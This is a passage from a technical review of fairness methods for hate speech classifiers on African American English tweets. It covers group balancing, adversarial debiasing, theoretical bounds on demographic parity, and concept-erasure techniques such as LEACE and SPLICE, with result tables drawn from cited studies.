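Balancing the groups should produce equal error rates if the error rate for each dialect depends only on how many examples of that dialect the model was trained on, and if this relationship is the same for both dialects.

Even so, equal numbers would not give the lowest overall error rate. *Representation Matters* (Rolf et al., 2021) showed that when data is equally valuable for every group, the best training mix for the population as a whole gives minorities more than their population share. Suppose that each group's error is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of examples, and that 10% of users write in AAE. The lowest average error then comes from a training set that is about 19% AAE.

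Real groups often don't behave like this. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 11 versions of the same data, raising one group's share from zero to 100% while keeping the total size fixed. They tested many attributes in chest X-rays, skin images, online comments with toxicity labels, and coloured pictures of digits. For some groups, the model did equally well whether it had seen only their examples or none. For others the share mattered; for example, accuracy on skin images from one source was almost 10% lower if the model had not trained on any of them.

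Scarcity did not predict which groups would benefit. Nor did poor initial performance or an uneven label mix. A better predictor was how differently the model represented the two groups internally. Alloula and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance, which compares examples that have the same label but come from different groups. It is 0 if the model's representations of the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is at most ε for every label, and two classifiers use the same representation but had different group shares in training, then for any group a:

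|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

Acc₁(a) and Acc₂(a) are the two classifiers' accuracies on group a, and Acc₁ and Acc₂ are their overall accuracies. If ε = 0.01 and the overall accuracies are equal, changing the mix can move a group's accuracy by at most two points. If ε is large, the effect can be large but need not be. In practice, the differences were modest. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by X-ray view or procedure raised average accuracy across the groups by about three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

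None of the four datasets concerns dialect. But if a classifier can recover dialect from an encoder's output 92% of the time, the two dialects must be far apart in that output, so under this theory the number of AAE examples may matter. The theory also covers only accuracy within a group, which can be high even when the false positive rate is high.

In speech recognition, scarce data clearly was the problem for Jamaican Patois. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in Caribbean-accented English, describes work by Madden and colleagues, who collected about 43 hours of Patois speech. The large version of Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, had a word error rate of 89% on Patois, while a smaller version fine-tuned on the new recordings had 30%. According to the formula Madden's group fitted, each doubling of the Patois data cuts the error rate by about another 17%.

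The model in that case was failing to recognise words in the dialect, and it learned them from the new recordings. The classifiers trained on Moji and the Davidson data had plenty of AAE examples, but much of what they learned from these was which label usually went with the dialect. Equalising group sizes leaves that association in place. Undersampling has a further disadvantage when scarcity is the problem, because it raises AAE's share of the data without adding any AAE examples. In the experiments of Alloula and colleagues, by contrast, a larger share also meant more examples.

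Recent work on African American English (AAE) has mostly changed the training data without testing group balance separately. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that dialect-aware fine-tuning made a language model, Latimer-4o-mini, fairer at recognising emotions in text rich in AAE. Both Latimer-4o-mini and GPT-4o-mini still missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often in AAE as in general American English.

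Another approach gives every group the same number of examples, the same mix of labels and the same sentences. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) did this for comments that mention identity groups, by copying each comment and swapping in the other groups' names. Training on the expanded set improved fairness on all three of the paper's measures in seven of nine combinations of model and attribute, and both exceptions involved race. Using synthetic examples to equalise only the share of toxic comments improved all three measures in two of the nine. The comparison is imperfect because the synthetic examples also raised the toxic share to about half and led the models to wrongly label more comments as toxic.

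The same idea is harder to apply to dialect because someone has to rewrite the whole tweet, not just swap a few names. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of tweets that express the same intent in AAE and in standard English, and fine-tunes a model to give both versions identical scores for the writer's traits.

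## Does adversarial debiasing work better on balanced data?

Adversarial debiasing tends to give steadier results on balanced data, and sometimes a smaller gap between dialects. But the one experiment that tests this on hate speech supports it only weakly, and the method has also worked well on heavily skewed data. Without changing the training data, it trains the classifier together with an adversary, a second model that predicts a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation, and adjusts that representation until the predictions fail. This is meant to stop the classifier from using dialect as a clue to the label, which making the groups equal in size does not do.

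### Gradient reversal

The two versions of adversarial debiasing that researchers have applied to hate speech have the same three parts. An encoder, E, turns a text x into a list of numbers, E(x). A classifier, C, predicts the target label y from those numbers, and an adversary, A, predicts the dialect z from the same numbers. The adversary is used only during training, so the finished system doesn't need to know the dialect of the tweets it classifies.

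Beutel and colleagues train all three parts at once. Let L be the loss on a single prediction and S the set of examples whose sensitive attribute the developer knows. They minimise

Loss = Σ L(C(E(x)), y) + Σ L(A(J(E(x))), z)

The first sum runs over the whole training set and the second only over S. Training normally works by computing the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each weight, and moving every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The function J changes this for the encoder. It passes E(x) to the adversary unaltered, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ, where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Each training step then has these effects:

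1. The classifier's weights move to reduce its errors on y.
2. The adversary's weights move to reduce its errors on z.
3. The encoder's weights move to reduce the classifier's loss and, because of the minus sign, to increase the adversary's loss.

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. A larger λ pushes the encoder harder to drop information about the sensitive attribute, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies the technique to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, at five strengths between 0 and 1.

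### Alternating training

Xia and colleagues train the parts in turns instead. They first train the encoder and classifier in the ordinary way, with no adversary, until performance stops improving. Then they alternate between two steps. In the first, they hold the encoder fixed and train the adversary to minimise

(1/N) Σ L(A(E(x)), z)

where N is the number of training texts. In the second, they hold the adversary fixed and train the encoder and classifier to minimise

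(1/N) Σ [α · L(C(E(x)), y) + (1 − α) · L(A(E(x)), 0.5)]

The last term compares the adversary's output with 0.5 rather than with the true dialect, so it is smallest when the adversary gives each dialect a probability of 50%. Gradient reversal instead pushes the adversary towards wrong answers, but if the adversary is wrong nearly every time, you can still recover the dialect by swapping its answers.

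The number α sets the balance between the classification and dialect terms. Xia and colleagues chose 0.05, which gives the dialect term 19 times the weight of the other. Larger values led to overfitting, and values near zero severely reduced accuracy.

They tested the method on an older neural network that reads a text word by word, and they did not balance either training set. On the Founta data, the false positive rate for "abusive" on AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. They also ran the classifier on 20,000 AAE tweets from the Blodgett collection, all of which they assumed to be harmless, and the share flagged as abusive fell from 16.4% to 14.3%.

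On the Davidson data, adversarial debiasing raised the false positive rate for "offensive" on AAE tweets from 38.3% to 42.6%. That is a difference of about two tweets, since the test set had only 49 harmless AAE tweets. But the rate on the Blodgett tweets also rose slightly, from 23.7% to 24.3%, and a small sample can't explain that increase. Xia and colleagues point to the labels, because annotators had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test set as toxic, compared with 71% in the Founta test set.

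These results show that an adversary can reduce false positives on AAE without balanced data. The paper reports false positive rates only for AAE, so it's unclear whether the gap between dialects narrowed.

### Balancing the adversary's sample

The idea that balance helps an adversary comes largely from an experiment on income. Beutel and colleagues used Adult, a standard dataset of individual records in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The sensitive attribute is gender. Men make up 67% of the records, and 30.6% of them earn more than $50,000. (The paper gives 16.5% for women, but it also states that women make up only 15% of the high earners, which implies about 11%.)

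The model was small, with a single hidden layer of 128 units. The classifier and the adversary drew their examples from separate streams, so the researchers could change the adversary's data without changing the classifier's. They trained the adversary either on samples with the natural gender mix or on samples that were half men and half women. They also varied the income labels in the sample and its size, from 500 to 4,000 people, and averaged the results of ten runs of each version.

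With no adversary, the model was 82.3% accurate and had a parity gap of 19.1 points. The equality gap was 10.8 points for low earners and 5.9 for high earners. Adversaries trained on gender-balanced samples reduced these gaps much more than adversaries trained on the natural mix, and their results varied much less from run to run, but they also lowered accuracy more. In most cases, even 500 examples, or 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect.

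Beutel and colleagues balanced only the small sample they gave the adversary, usually 2,000 people. The classifier still learned from the full training set, which was two-thirds men. Iftimie and Zinn later cited this work as their reason for undersampling the main training set, but the income experiment did not test that.

It is also unclear whether balancing the data improved the adversary or only had the same effect as raising λ, which also increases fairness and reduces accuracy. Balancing is an improvement if it gives more fairness for the same loss of accuracy. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) tested this in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, using the Moji tweets and the online biographies. While training the adversary, they weighted each example in inverse proportion to how common its group was within its target label. They then measured each model's distance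 from an ideal point that combined the best accuracy with the best fairness.

Balancing brought no improvement. When Han and colleagues picked the fairest model that lost at most 5% of accuracy, the distance on Moji was 30.1 without balancing and 30.2 with it. On the biographies, it was 42.6 without and 43.4 with. Balancing didn't help under a looser limit of 10% either. The test differs from the income experiment because Han and colleagues used the balanced weights only when training the adversary and kept the natural proportions when updating the encoder, whereas a balanced sample affects both.

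### Which labels the adversary sees

The adversary's training sample also determines which kind of fairness the method targets. Suppose the adversary is trained on both harmless and abusive tweets. If it cannot predict their dialect, the representation carries no information about dialect. Any classifier built on that representation will then satisfy demographic parity, meaning that it flags both dialects equally often.

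Now suppose the adversary is given only harmless tweets. The encoder then has to remove information about dialect from harmless tweets but may still keep it for abusive ones, for instance where a slur is specific to one group. The classifier will treat harmless tweets in both dialects alike, which is equal opportunity.

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, turned this connection into a guarantee. They score an adversary by adding up the shares of each group that it identifies correctly and subtracting 1:

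Score = P(A = AAE | z = AAE) + P(A = WAE | z = WAE) − 1

Take any classifier that uses the representation and flags AAE more often than WAE. An adversary could copy it by answering "AAE" for every flagged tweet and "WAE" for every other. Its score would be

P(ŷ = 1 | z = AAE) + [1 − P(ŷ = 1 | z = WAE)] − 1

which is the parity gap. The best possible adversary must score at least as high, so its score is an upper limit on the parity gap of every classifier that uses the representation.

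In the invented test set from the first section, the classifier flagged 90% of the AAE tweets and 40% of the WAE tweets, so the copying adversary scores 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, equal to the parity gap of 50 points. Among harmless tweets only, the classifier flagged 45% of the AAE tweets and 10% of the WAE tweets, so the adversary scores 0.45 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.35, equal to the equality gap for harmless tweets.

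This score weights both dialects equally, however rare one is. If 17% of the tweets are AAE, an adversary that always predicts "WAE" is right 83% of the time but scores zero. That is a reason to balance the adversary's data or its loss, even when the classifier trains on all the data. For equalized odds, Madras and colleagues also give the adversary the target label and weight all four combinations of group and label equally. However, the guarantee requires the best possible adversary, which training may not produce.

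The results of the income experiment broadly fitted the theory. The equality gap for high earners narrowed most with samples of high earners, and likewise for low earners. Samples with both labels improved every measure.

In a more recent test on the same dataset, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) report in *FairSplit* that an adversarial method cut the parity gap from 19.4 to 6.1 points but widened the equal opportunity gap from 9.3 to 21.8. They had selected the settings with the smallest parity gap, which favours that measure. Still, some conflict between the two measures is expected, because men in this dataset earn more than $50,000 far more often than women. A classifier can predict high incomes equally often for both only with error rates that differ between them.

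### The test on hate speech

Iftimie and Zinn applied both methods to hate speech detection, with RoBERTa as the encoder. They used the two group-balanced training sets described earlier, one with label skew and one with the same label mix in each group. The classifier predicted one of the four Founta labels.

Here are the main results, in percent, with the gaps in percentage points:

| Training set and method | Accuracy | AAE wrongly labelled abusive | WAE wrongly labelled abusive | Gap | Equality gap for normal tweets |
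|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed labels, no debiasing | 80.1 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 18.6 |
| Skewed labels, alternating | 81.4 | 8.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 13.5 |
| Skewed labels, gradient reversal | 80.8 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 16.2 |
| Matched labels, no debiasing | 77.7 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 19.9 |
| Matched labels, alternating | 77.0 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 15.0 |
| Matched labels, gradient reversal | 74.9 | 8.6 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 13.5 |

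The last column shows how much less often the classifier recognised normal AAE tweets than normal WAE tweets. The paper's two tables of fairness measures swap the last two values between the methods. The order here follows the appendix, where the accuracy figures beside these values fit the methods' names.

With skewed labels, debiasing barely changed the gap in wrong "abusive" labels. Matching the label mixes first widened the gap to 5.8 points, but debiasing then cut it to 3.9 or 2.7. Iftimie and Zinn conclude that adversarial debiasing works best when the training set has no label skew.

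### How well the numbers support that conclusion

The paper calls the errors in these columns false positive rates, but they appear to be shares of all the tweets in a dialect, not of its harmless tweets. In a two-label version of the experiment, each dialect's accuracy and errors add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Since fewer AAE tweets are harmless, the figures understate the risk to someone who writes a harmless tweet in AAE.

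The equality gap for normal tweets avoids this problem, but its results are less favourable. Debiasing narrowed the gap from 18.6 points to 13.5 and 16.2 with skewed labels, and from a higher starting point of 19.9 to 15.0 and 13.5 with matched labels. The two training sets gave almost the same result after debiasing, so matching the labels increased the improvement more than it reduced the remaining disparity.

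The gap in wrong "abusive" labels also narrowed partly because WAE got worse: with gradient reversal, errors fell by 2.1 points on AAE and rose by 1.0 on WAE. Wrong "hateful" labels became more common in both dialects. The table below adds the two kinds of error for the matched training set. Some of these errors are abusive tweets labeled hateful, or the reverse, so not every error affects a harmless tweet.

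| Matched labels | AAE wrongly labelled abusive or hateful | WAE wrongly labelled abusive or hateful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 12.2 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Alternating | 13.0 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| Gradient reversal | 12.0 | 8.9 | 3.1 |

By this measure, debiasing hardly helped AAE speakers. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the classifier made more errors on WAE tweets. With skewed labels and debiasing, the totals for AAE were lower, at 11.4% and 10.8%.

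The parity gap for "abusive" widened with matched labels, from 7.3 points to about 10 with either method. The published values are hard to interpret, however. They are negative, which by the paper's formula means the classifier labelled AAE tweets abusive less often than WAE tweets. But the undebiased classifier found a larger share of the abusive tweets in AAE than in WAE and wrongly labelled more AAE tweets abusive, and the data has more abusive tweets in AAE. All three should make the difference positive.

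There was no clear gain in the two-label version, where the classifier only had to separate harmful tweets (abusive or hateful) from harmless ones (normal or spam). With matched labels, the equality gap for harmless tweets was 9.8 points before debiasing, 11.2 after alternating training and 9.2 after gradient reversal. Iftimie and Zinn suggest that the simpler task left less disparity to remove. That may be so, but a gap of nearly ten points is not negligible, and this distinction is the main one for a platform that removes both abusive and hateful posts.

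They also tried several values of λ and report no repeated runs. The results of adversarial training can vary a good deal by chance. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues found that the gap remaining after training with a single adversary on Moji had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over five runs. The improvements of 1.9 and 3.1 points in the hate speech experiment are smaller than that, though the comparison is rough because the data and the measure differ.

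The matched training set probably also has a larger share of abusive and hateful tweets, which could by itself explain why the matched versions were less accurate and made more errors on WAE.

### Did the adversaries remove dialect?

Iftimie and Zinn also tested how well each encoder's output predicted dialect. Before debiasing, with skewed labels, a dialect classifier was 83% accurate, which they take as a further sign of the disparity. But always guessing WAE would be about as accurate, because their overall and per-dialect figures imply that only about 17% of the test tweets are AAE. One dialect classifier in their appendix always predicts WAE and scores 82.8%.

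Recall averaged over the two dialects is a better measure, because guessing scores 50% whatever the proportion of each dialect. The 83% classifier had an average recall of only 52%. With matched labels, the undebiased model scored 72.5%, so its representation did contain information about dialect.

After debiasing, dialect accuracy fell below 35% in every four-label version. In three of the four, average recall was between 26% and 28%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Swapping the dialect classifier's two answers would raise it to between 72% and 74%. For gradient reversal with matched labels, the swapped figure is 71.9%, almost exactly what the undebiased model achieved. The encoder had made the classifier wrong without removing the dialect information. Only alternating training with matched labels came close to guessing, with an average recall of 47%.

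Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had already warned against trusting the adversary's own score. They used gradient reversal on about 166,000 tweets from the Blodgett collection, with sentiment as the target label. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to predict dialect from its output. They did this for two datasets, both with equal numbers of AAE and WAE tweets. In one, the dialects had the same mix of happy and sad tweets. In the other, the mix was 80 to 20 for one dialect and 20 to 80 for the other.

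| Training data | Dialect recovered, no adversary | Dialect recovered, with adversary | Sentiment accuracy, no adversary | Sentiment accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched labels | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Skewed labels | 73.5% | 60.6% | 79.5% | 76.8% |

Guessing would recover the dialect 50% of the time. With matched labels, the new classifier still recovered it 56% of the time, although the adversary's drop to 49% accuracy had suggested that no dialect information remained. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new classifier reached 59.7%.

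More dialect information remained after training on skewed labels than on matched ones, even though the adversary removed more of it, nearly 13 points compared with 8.5. Using five adversaries reduced the recovery rate further, to 54.8% with matched labels and 58.6% with skewed ones. Larger adversaries made the recovery rate worse on the skewed data.

### Fairness on skewed and balanced tweets

The same distinction between the remaining disparity and the improvement appears when researchers measure fairness directly. Subramanian and colleagues included a method with several adversaries in the Moji experiment described earlier, which varied only the label skew. The gaps are in percentage points:

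| AAE share of happy tweets | No debiasing | With adversaries | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 17 | −4 |
| 60% | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| 70% | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| 80% | 39 | 24 | 15 |

Adversarial debiasing left the smallest gap on data with no skew, but the plain model's gap on that data was even smaller. Debiasing helped most where the skew was greatest. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern Iftimie and Zinn describe, in which adversaries achieve little until the groups have the same mix of labels.

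With more tuning, adversaries did even better on skewed data. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han and colleagues trained on the standard version of Moji, which has an 80% skew. The gap was 38.8 points with no debiasing, 7.1 with one adversary and 5.3 with several. The model with several adversaries was about as accurate as the one with no debiasing (71.9% compared with 72.3%). The model with one adversary was less reliable, with an average accuracy of 68.1% and a standard deviation of 10 points across runs.

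How evenly the labels themselves are divided does seem to matter. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han and colleagues reported steady results for most debiasing methods on data in which half the tweets were happy and half sad. When 90% were happy, the fairness of the adversarial methods depended on the skew, while undersampling and reweighting remained steady. Hate speech datasets rarely have evenly divided labels, so results from the standard version of Moji may make adversarial methods look more robust than they would be in moderation.

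*Balancing out Bias* provides the most direct test. Han and colleagues undersampled the main training set within each label, then trained adversaries on what remained. On Moji, the combination left a gap of 14.3 points, compared with 18.5 for several adversaries alone and 23.2 for undersampling alone. (These gaps may not be comparable with the 5.3 points above, which cover both labels.) As in the income experiment, the results also became steadier, with the standard deviation falling from 2.0 points to 0.2. But accuracy was lower, at 72.2% compared with 74.5% for the adversaries alone.

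Reweighting the classifier's loss instead of deleting tweets brought no such benefit. The gap was 18.9 points, about the same as with adversaries alone. One possible reason is that undersampling changes the data for both the classifier and the adversary, while Han and colleagues applied the weights only to the classifier's part of the loss.

On the biographies, adversaries trained on balanced data again left a smaller gap than adversaries alone, at 9.9 points compared with 12.6. But undersampling alone left a gap of only 9.7 points.

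## How does a difference in label mix limit debiasing?

When dialects differ in their mix of labels, a text's label gives information about its dialect. A method that completely hides dialect must therefore hide some of the information the classifier needs to recognise abuse. Choosing demographic parity as the fairness criterion forces errors whenever the label mixes differ, but choosing equal opportunity does not.

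### The leak through the label

In the Founta counts of Maronikolakis and colleagues, 86.8% of AAE tweets and 19.5% of WAE tweets are offensive or hateful. Call these tweets harmful, and take 1,000 tweets from each dialect. Someone who sees only the labels, not the texts, can guess "AAE" for every harmful tweet and "WAE" for every neutral one. That is right for 868 AAE tweets and 805 WAE tweets, or 84% of the total. With equal groups and two labels, the best possible accuracy is

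1/2 + |r(AAE) − r(WAE)| / 2

where r(z) is the share of harmful tweets in dialect z, known as the base rate. If the label mixes match, the accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

In the original data, where only 9% of the tweets are AAE, guessing a tweet's dialect from its label is no more accurate than always guessing "WAE". Yet AAE makes up 30% of the harmful tweets and less than 2% of the neutral ones.

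If a representation contains enough information to predict the labels perfectly, an adversary can use the same information to guess the dialect. On the group-balanced data, it would be right at least 84% of the time. Debiasing can lower the adversary's accuracy to 50% only by removing information about abuse.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026), a paper on images, calls this kind of guessing imputation. It distinguishes imputation from conditional leakage, which is the information a representation contains about the group among examples with the same label. Conditional leakage is the greater danger for a harmless AAE tweet, because it lets a classifier treat the tweet differently from a harmless WAE one.

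### The least error that demographic parity allows

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out how much accuracy demographic parity must cost. Let Err(z) be the share of tweets in dialect z that the classifier gets wrong. If it flags both dialects at the same rate, then

Err(AAE) + Err(WAE) ≥ |r(AAE) − r(WAE)|

The proof is short. Let q be the share of tweets that the classifier flags. If a dialect has a share r of harmful tweets, the classifier must get at least |r − q| of them wrong, since the flags and the labels could agree on every tweet only if r and q were equal. Under demographic parity, q is the same for both dialects, so

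Err(AAE) + Err(WAE) ≥ |r(AAE) − q| + |q − r(WAE)| ≥ |r(AAE) − r(WAE)|

The last step holds by the triangle inequality, since the distance between two numbers is never more than the sum of their distances from q. The proof applies to any model and any amount of training data.

If a classifier flags both dialects at the same rate, its two error rates on the Founta labels must add up to at least 67 points, so at least one dialect has an error rate of 34% or more. A classifier could reach the 67-point minimum by flagging 19.5% of each dialect. It could then label every WAE tweet correctly, but it would miss 673 of the 868 harmful tweets in every 1,000 AAE tweets. If it flagged 86.8% of each dialect instead, it could label every AAE tweet correctly, but it would wrongly flag 673 of the 805 neutral tweets in every 1,000 WAE tweets.

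Group sizes don't affect the sum of the two groups' error rates, but they do affect the average error. On the original training set, the lowest overall error rate that achieves parity is only about 6%, reached by making all the errors on AAE. Making the groups equal in size raises this minimum to 34%, however the errors are divided, but it also removes the incentive to concentrate errors on the smaller dialect.

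Zhao and Gordon also cover classifiers that only come close to parity. Such a classifier's error rates on the two dialects must add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the parity gap. If a classifier gets 20% of the Founta tweets wrong in each dialect, its error rates add up to 40 points, so its parity gap must be at least 27 points.

The bound is a minimum, so it may not matter much if a classifier already makes more errors than the bound requires. Zhao and Gordon trained an adversary on the Adult income data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are high earners. Under exact parity, the bound is the difference between those rates, 19.7 points.

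| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 18.9 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 28.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0 |

Most of the parity gap disappeared with a two-point increase in error. Stronger debiasing then raised the errors by another 6.5 points and hardly narrowed the gap. On the Founta labels, the minimum of 67 points rules out a similar result for a reasonably accurate classifier.

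"Error" here means disagreement with the labels, which may be wrong. Suppose only 19.5% of the AAE tweets were really harmful. A classifier that judged every tweet correctly would satisfy parity but disagree with at least 67% of the AAE labels. Whether fairness constraints can recover such a classifier from biased labels is a separate question.

### Why equal opportunity escapes the bound

Equal opportunity compares only harmless tweets, which all have the same label, so their dialect can't be predicted from the label. A perfect classifier therefore satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds, whatever the base rates. Real classifiers are imperfect and may lose some accuracy when a developer equalises their error rates, but a difference in label mix does not by itself make this loss unavoidable.

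Hiding dialect overall and hiding it within each label are conflicting aims. He and colleagues prove this for linear scores, which are weighted sums of the numbers in a representation. Imagine a score that averages 0 for harmless tweets and 10 for harmful ones in both dialects. With the Founta label mixes, its overall average is 1.95 for WAE and 8.68 for AAE, so the score reveals dialect. To make the averages equal while keeping harmful and harmless tweets 10 points apart, every AAE score has to fall by 6.73:

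| Invented average scores | Harmless | Harmful | All tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAE | 0 | 10 | 1.95 |
| AAE, dialect hidden within each label | 0 | 10 | 8.68 |
| AAE, dialect hidden overall | −6.73 | 3.27 | 1.95 |

With a cut-off of 5, the classifier would flag a typical harmful WAE tweet but miss a typical harmful AAE one. More generally, if the base rates differ, a linear score that has the same average for both dialects, overall and within each label, must also have the same average for harmful and harmless tweets.

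### Matched training data and skewed test data

Within-class balance removes the conflict from the training set by giving both dialects the same base rate. The Zhao and Gordon bound then falls to zero, and the label no longer helps predict the dialect. Zhao and Gordon suggest a similar approach for future work, weighting examples to equalize the base rates during training.

The conflict returns when the classifier runs on tweets with the original label mix. Suppose a classifier trained on matched data flags 90% of harmful tweets and 10% of harmless ones in both dialects. On the matched data, it flags both dialects equally often. On test data with the Founta mix, it flags 79% of AAE tweets and 26% of WAE tweets, a parity gap of 54 points. The equality gaps remain zero if the tweets under each label are of the same kind as in training.

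Predicting dialect from the flags alone would again be correct for 77% of the tweets in a test set with dialect groups of equal size, even if the adversary had done no better than chance in training.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility results for fair representations*. If the mix of texts can change, no fixed representation guarantees demographic parity for every classifier built on it, unless the classifiers give everyone the same answer. Similarly, except in trivial cases, one representation cannot guarantee equalized odds for two different labelling tasks while allowing accurate predictions in both. One exception is when the groups have equal base rates in both tasks.

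These results rule out a fairness guarantee that covers every possible classifier, including one that a malicious developer designs to discriminate. A particular classifier may still be fair. But a platform that changes its definition of hateful speech has in effect created a new task, so it would need to check fairness again.

### What happens when researchers erase dialect

Researchers can also try to remove dialect from a representation after training. One method, null-space projection, trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the dialect from the representation. It then deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats both steps until a new probe can no longer predict the dialect.

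Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show how correlation with the label can make this fail. They assume favourable conditions, in which the representation stores the dialect separately from the features needed for the task, and the dialect part is enough to identify every tweet's dialect. The probe may still use the task features, because training favours a wide margin between the groups and those features can widen it for the hardest examples. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the task features, and later rounds of deletion cannot repair them.

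They tested this on four datasets, including the Twitter sentiment data that Elazar and Goldberg had used. They began with classifiers trained on examples from only one group, so group membership could not help them predict the label. A sound method should leave such a classifier unchanged, but repeated projection reduced its sentiment accuracy to below 60%, where guessing gives 50%, at every nonzero level of correlation they tried. In an artificial dataset, stopping early left a classifier that relied on the unwanted attribute more than before.

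Results on Moji fit this account. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han and colleagues compared eight debiasing methods with a plain model. When half the tweets were happy, the plain model's results varied with the label skew, and null-space projection was the only debiasing method whose results did too.

Adversarial training has a related weakness. Kumar and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that an encoder can keep some information about the group and still leave the adversary no more accurate than if the encoder had removed it all. Keeping that information may also separate the task labels by a wider margin, so training can select such an encoder. On the Twitter sentiment data, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the classifier's reliance on the group, but well-tuned adversaries greatly reduced the gap on Moji.

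The probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret. In an experiment with pairs of sentences, it stopped falling at about the level a probe could reach from the label alone. Even completely removing the unwanted attribute could not have lowered it further, because the features that predict the label would still predict the attribute. On group-balanced Founta data, a probe could reach 84% from the label alone if the representation predicted the labels perfectly. A probe with this accuracy might be using only the label, or it might be using dialect features that a classifier could exploit. Kumar and colleagues suggest two alternatives to erasure: training on pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted attribute, or placing fairness constraints on the predictions instead of on the representation.

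### Erasure without a probe

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) avoid the faulty probe. They prove that linear classifiers can predict the dialect no better than a constant guess exactly when both dialects have the same average representation. Their method, also called LEACE, makes the smallest change to the representations that equalizes these averages. Every linear score then has the same average in both dialects, which is a form of demographic parity. The Zhao and Gordon proof also works for these scores if error is the average distance between the score and the label, coded as 0 or 1.

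With two dialects, LEACE removes one direction, given by the covariance between the representation E and the dialect z. He and colleagues split this covariance into two parts:

Cov(E, z) = [average covariance within each label] + Cov(y, z) · [mean of E for harmful tweets − mean of E for harmless tweets]

The last part points along the difference between harmful and harmless tweets, so removing it makes them harder to tell apart. Its weight, Cov(y, z), is zero when the groups have the same label mix. On the group-balanced Founta data, the weight is 0.17, and the maximum for groups of equal size is 0.25.

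Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proposed SPLICE, a method that makes the covariance with the unwanted attribute zero but leaves the covariance with the task label unchanged. In one test, they erased language as an attribute of online comments in English, German and French, then retrained a classifier to detect toxic comments. They varied the correlation between language and toxicity in the training data but kept it at zero in the test data. As the correlation grew, SPLICE did better than LEACE, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the combination of language and label that was classified worst.

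That advantage depends on how the classifier is trained. Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if a developer retrains a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). They used regularisation in the toxicity test. SPLICE keeps the linear signal for the label and hides the attribute overall, so it must still leave some trace of the attribute within at least one label whenever the base rates differ.

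Both methods protect only against linear classifiers. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, ask how much information can survive if no classifier of any kind can recover the attribute. Writing X for the original representation and X′ for the erased one, their limit is

I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | z)

The left side is the information that X′ retains about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once the dialect is known. Their method reaches this limit when each AAE representation can be paired with an equally common WAE one. It then gives both the same new representation. This keeps as much information as possible about the original text, but not necessarily about whether the text is abusive, since a harmful tweet could be paired with a harmless one. Any classifier built on the new representations satisfies demographic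 parity, so the 67-point minimum still applies to the Founta labels.

In a test on toxic comments, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used the method to erase information about religion from the output of an OpenAI text embedding model. It balanced fairness and accuracy better than the other methods they tried, with little increase in prediction error. The bound allows this if toxicity varies little with religion in the data.

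### Erasing dialect within each label

He and colleagues instead aim for a linear form of equalized odds, in which every linear score has the same average for both groups among examples with the same label. Their version of LEACE removes the differences between groups within each label but leaves the association that comes from the label itself, so it gives up demographic parity.

They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays, with collapsed lungs as the task label and the presence of a chest tube as the attribute to hide. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. This 77-point difference is similar to the 67-point difference in the Founta data. The scores below give the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

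| Method | Detecting a collapsed lung, linear model | Detecting a tube among images with the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.907 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.771 |
| LEACE within each label | 0.865 | 0.767 |

Erasing within each label avoided about three-quarters of the loss that ordinary LEACE caused, and hid the tube about as well. After ordinary LEACE, collapsed lungs with a tube became harder to detect than those without one. In the table of invented scores, harmful AAE tweets likewise become harder to detect than other harmful tweets.

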